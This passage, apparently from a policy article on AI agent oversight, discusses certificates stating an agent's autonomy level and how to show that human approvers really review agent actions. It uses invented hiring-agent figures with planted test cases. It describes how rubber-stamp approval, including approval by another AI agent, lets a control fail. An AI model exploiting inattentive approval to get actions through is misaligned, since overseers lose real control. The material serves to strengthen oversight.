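That last proposal needs evidence that reviewers can still catch a bad action at the remaining approval points, as well as a good record from the agent, because people tend to stop checking machines that usually behave well. The report's evidence on fatigue comes largely from companies' own statements, which show that the industry recognises the problem but not how large it is.

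### Certificates of autonomy

Feng and colleagues instead propose a digital certificate stating the highest of their five levels at which an agent may operate. They suggest that a third party issue it: a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, a non-profit such as the evaluation group METR, or a company.

The developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", a structured argument with evidence that the agent behaves at the stated level and no higher. The idea comes from safety cases, which explain why a system is safe in a particular setting. The certifier would run private tests, then issue the certificate or ask for a revised agent or case. Other developers and agents could read the certificate before working with the agent.

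A certificate would cover one set of technical specifications, including the model, prompts and tools, in one operating environment. It would have no fixed term, but a change to the specifications or the environment could invalidate it. For example, a new tool for altering a database could create new situations in which the agent needs approval. The developer would then have to apply again, though minor updates would get a quicker review.

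For an agent at level 4, where the user is an approver, the certificate could confirm that the agent stops and asks before consequential actions. It would not show whether the approver considers each request before answering. Suppose a company uses the certificate to argue that its payment agent is safe because a person approves every transfer. If that person approves 500 transfers a day without reading them, the argument fails even though the agent has behaved as certified. The approver could also be another AI agent.

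One remedy would be to treat the reviewer as part of the operating environment. The certificate could list who reviews requests, how many they handle and how many planted errors they catch. It would then lapse if the company doubled the reviewers' workload, as it would if the developer added a tool.

### Proving that reviewers review

A company might use an agent to screen job applicants and propose rejections, which a team of recruiters must approve. Both the AI Act's high-risk rules and Article 22 of the GDPR could apply. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that when companies have to document human oversight, they often point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough. Such a chart doesn't show whether the people responsible for reviewing decisions actually review them.

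The company could start by keeping a record of each decision. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on Futurium, the Commission's discussion platform, gives the example of a doctor who overrides an AI recommendation, and asks whether the hospital could show six months later what the doctor saw, which version of the model produced the recommendation and whether the doctor could have intervened. For each applicant, the company would save the file, the agent's reasons and the recruiter's answer as they stood at the time. The Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs could end by the time a rejected applicant complains, so the company may need to keep some records longer, within the limits of privacy law.

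It would also need evidence of how well the reviewers perform. The figures below are invented and cover three months with 10,000 real proposals. The planted cases use fictional applicants, so no one can lose a job because of the tests.

| Record | Result | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Planted wrong rejections | Recruiters refused 150 of 200 | Which kinds of error they missed |
| Planted correct rejections | Recruiters refused 10 of 200 | Whether they can explain those refusals |
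| Time per real decision | 90 seconds on average | Whether the staff schedule allowed that much time |
| Real refusals | 600 of 10,000 | Whether the applicants then went forward |
| Authority to stop | Recruiters paused the agent twice | Whether they needed a manager's permission, and how fast it stopped |

The planted cases are the most direct evidence. Recruiters refused 75% of the wrong rejections (95% confidence interval about 69% to 81%) but only 5% of the correct ones, so they could tell the two apart. They may still have caught far fewer of the subtle errors than the average suggests. If half of the planted errors were obvious and half subtle, recruiters might have caught 95 of 100 obvious errors and only 55 of 100 subtle ones.

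Review times are more useful for showing that a workload was impossible than for proving that reviewers paid attention. At 90 seconds each, 10,000 decisions take 250 hours. If the team had only 100 hours in total, reviewers cannot have averaged more than 36 seconds per decision, even if the software recorded longer times because files sat open.

The 6% refusal rate means little without the number of refusals that managers reversed. If they reversed 590 of the 600, the recruiters probably lacked the authority that both Article 26 and the GDPR guidelines call for. Two real pauses of the agent are better evidence of a power to stop it than a sentence in a job description. A company with no real pauses could test that power with a drill.

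Neither law sets a minimum detection rate, so the company would have to justify a process that misses one wrong rejection in four. If the recruiters had caught only 27 of the 200, roughly the rate of Anthropic's testers, the organisational chart, training certificates and signed approvals could look the same. Under Green's approach, the company could not then count the recruiters as a safeguard until it had changed the display, the workload or the agent and retested the recruiters.
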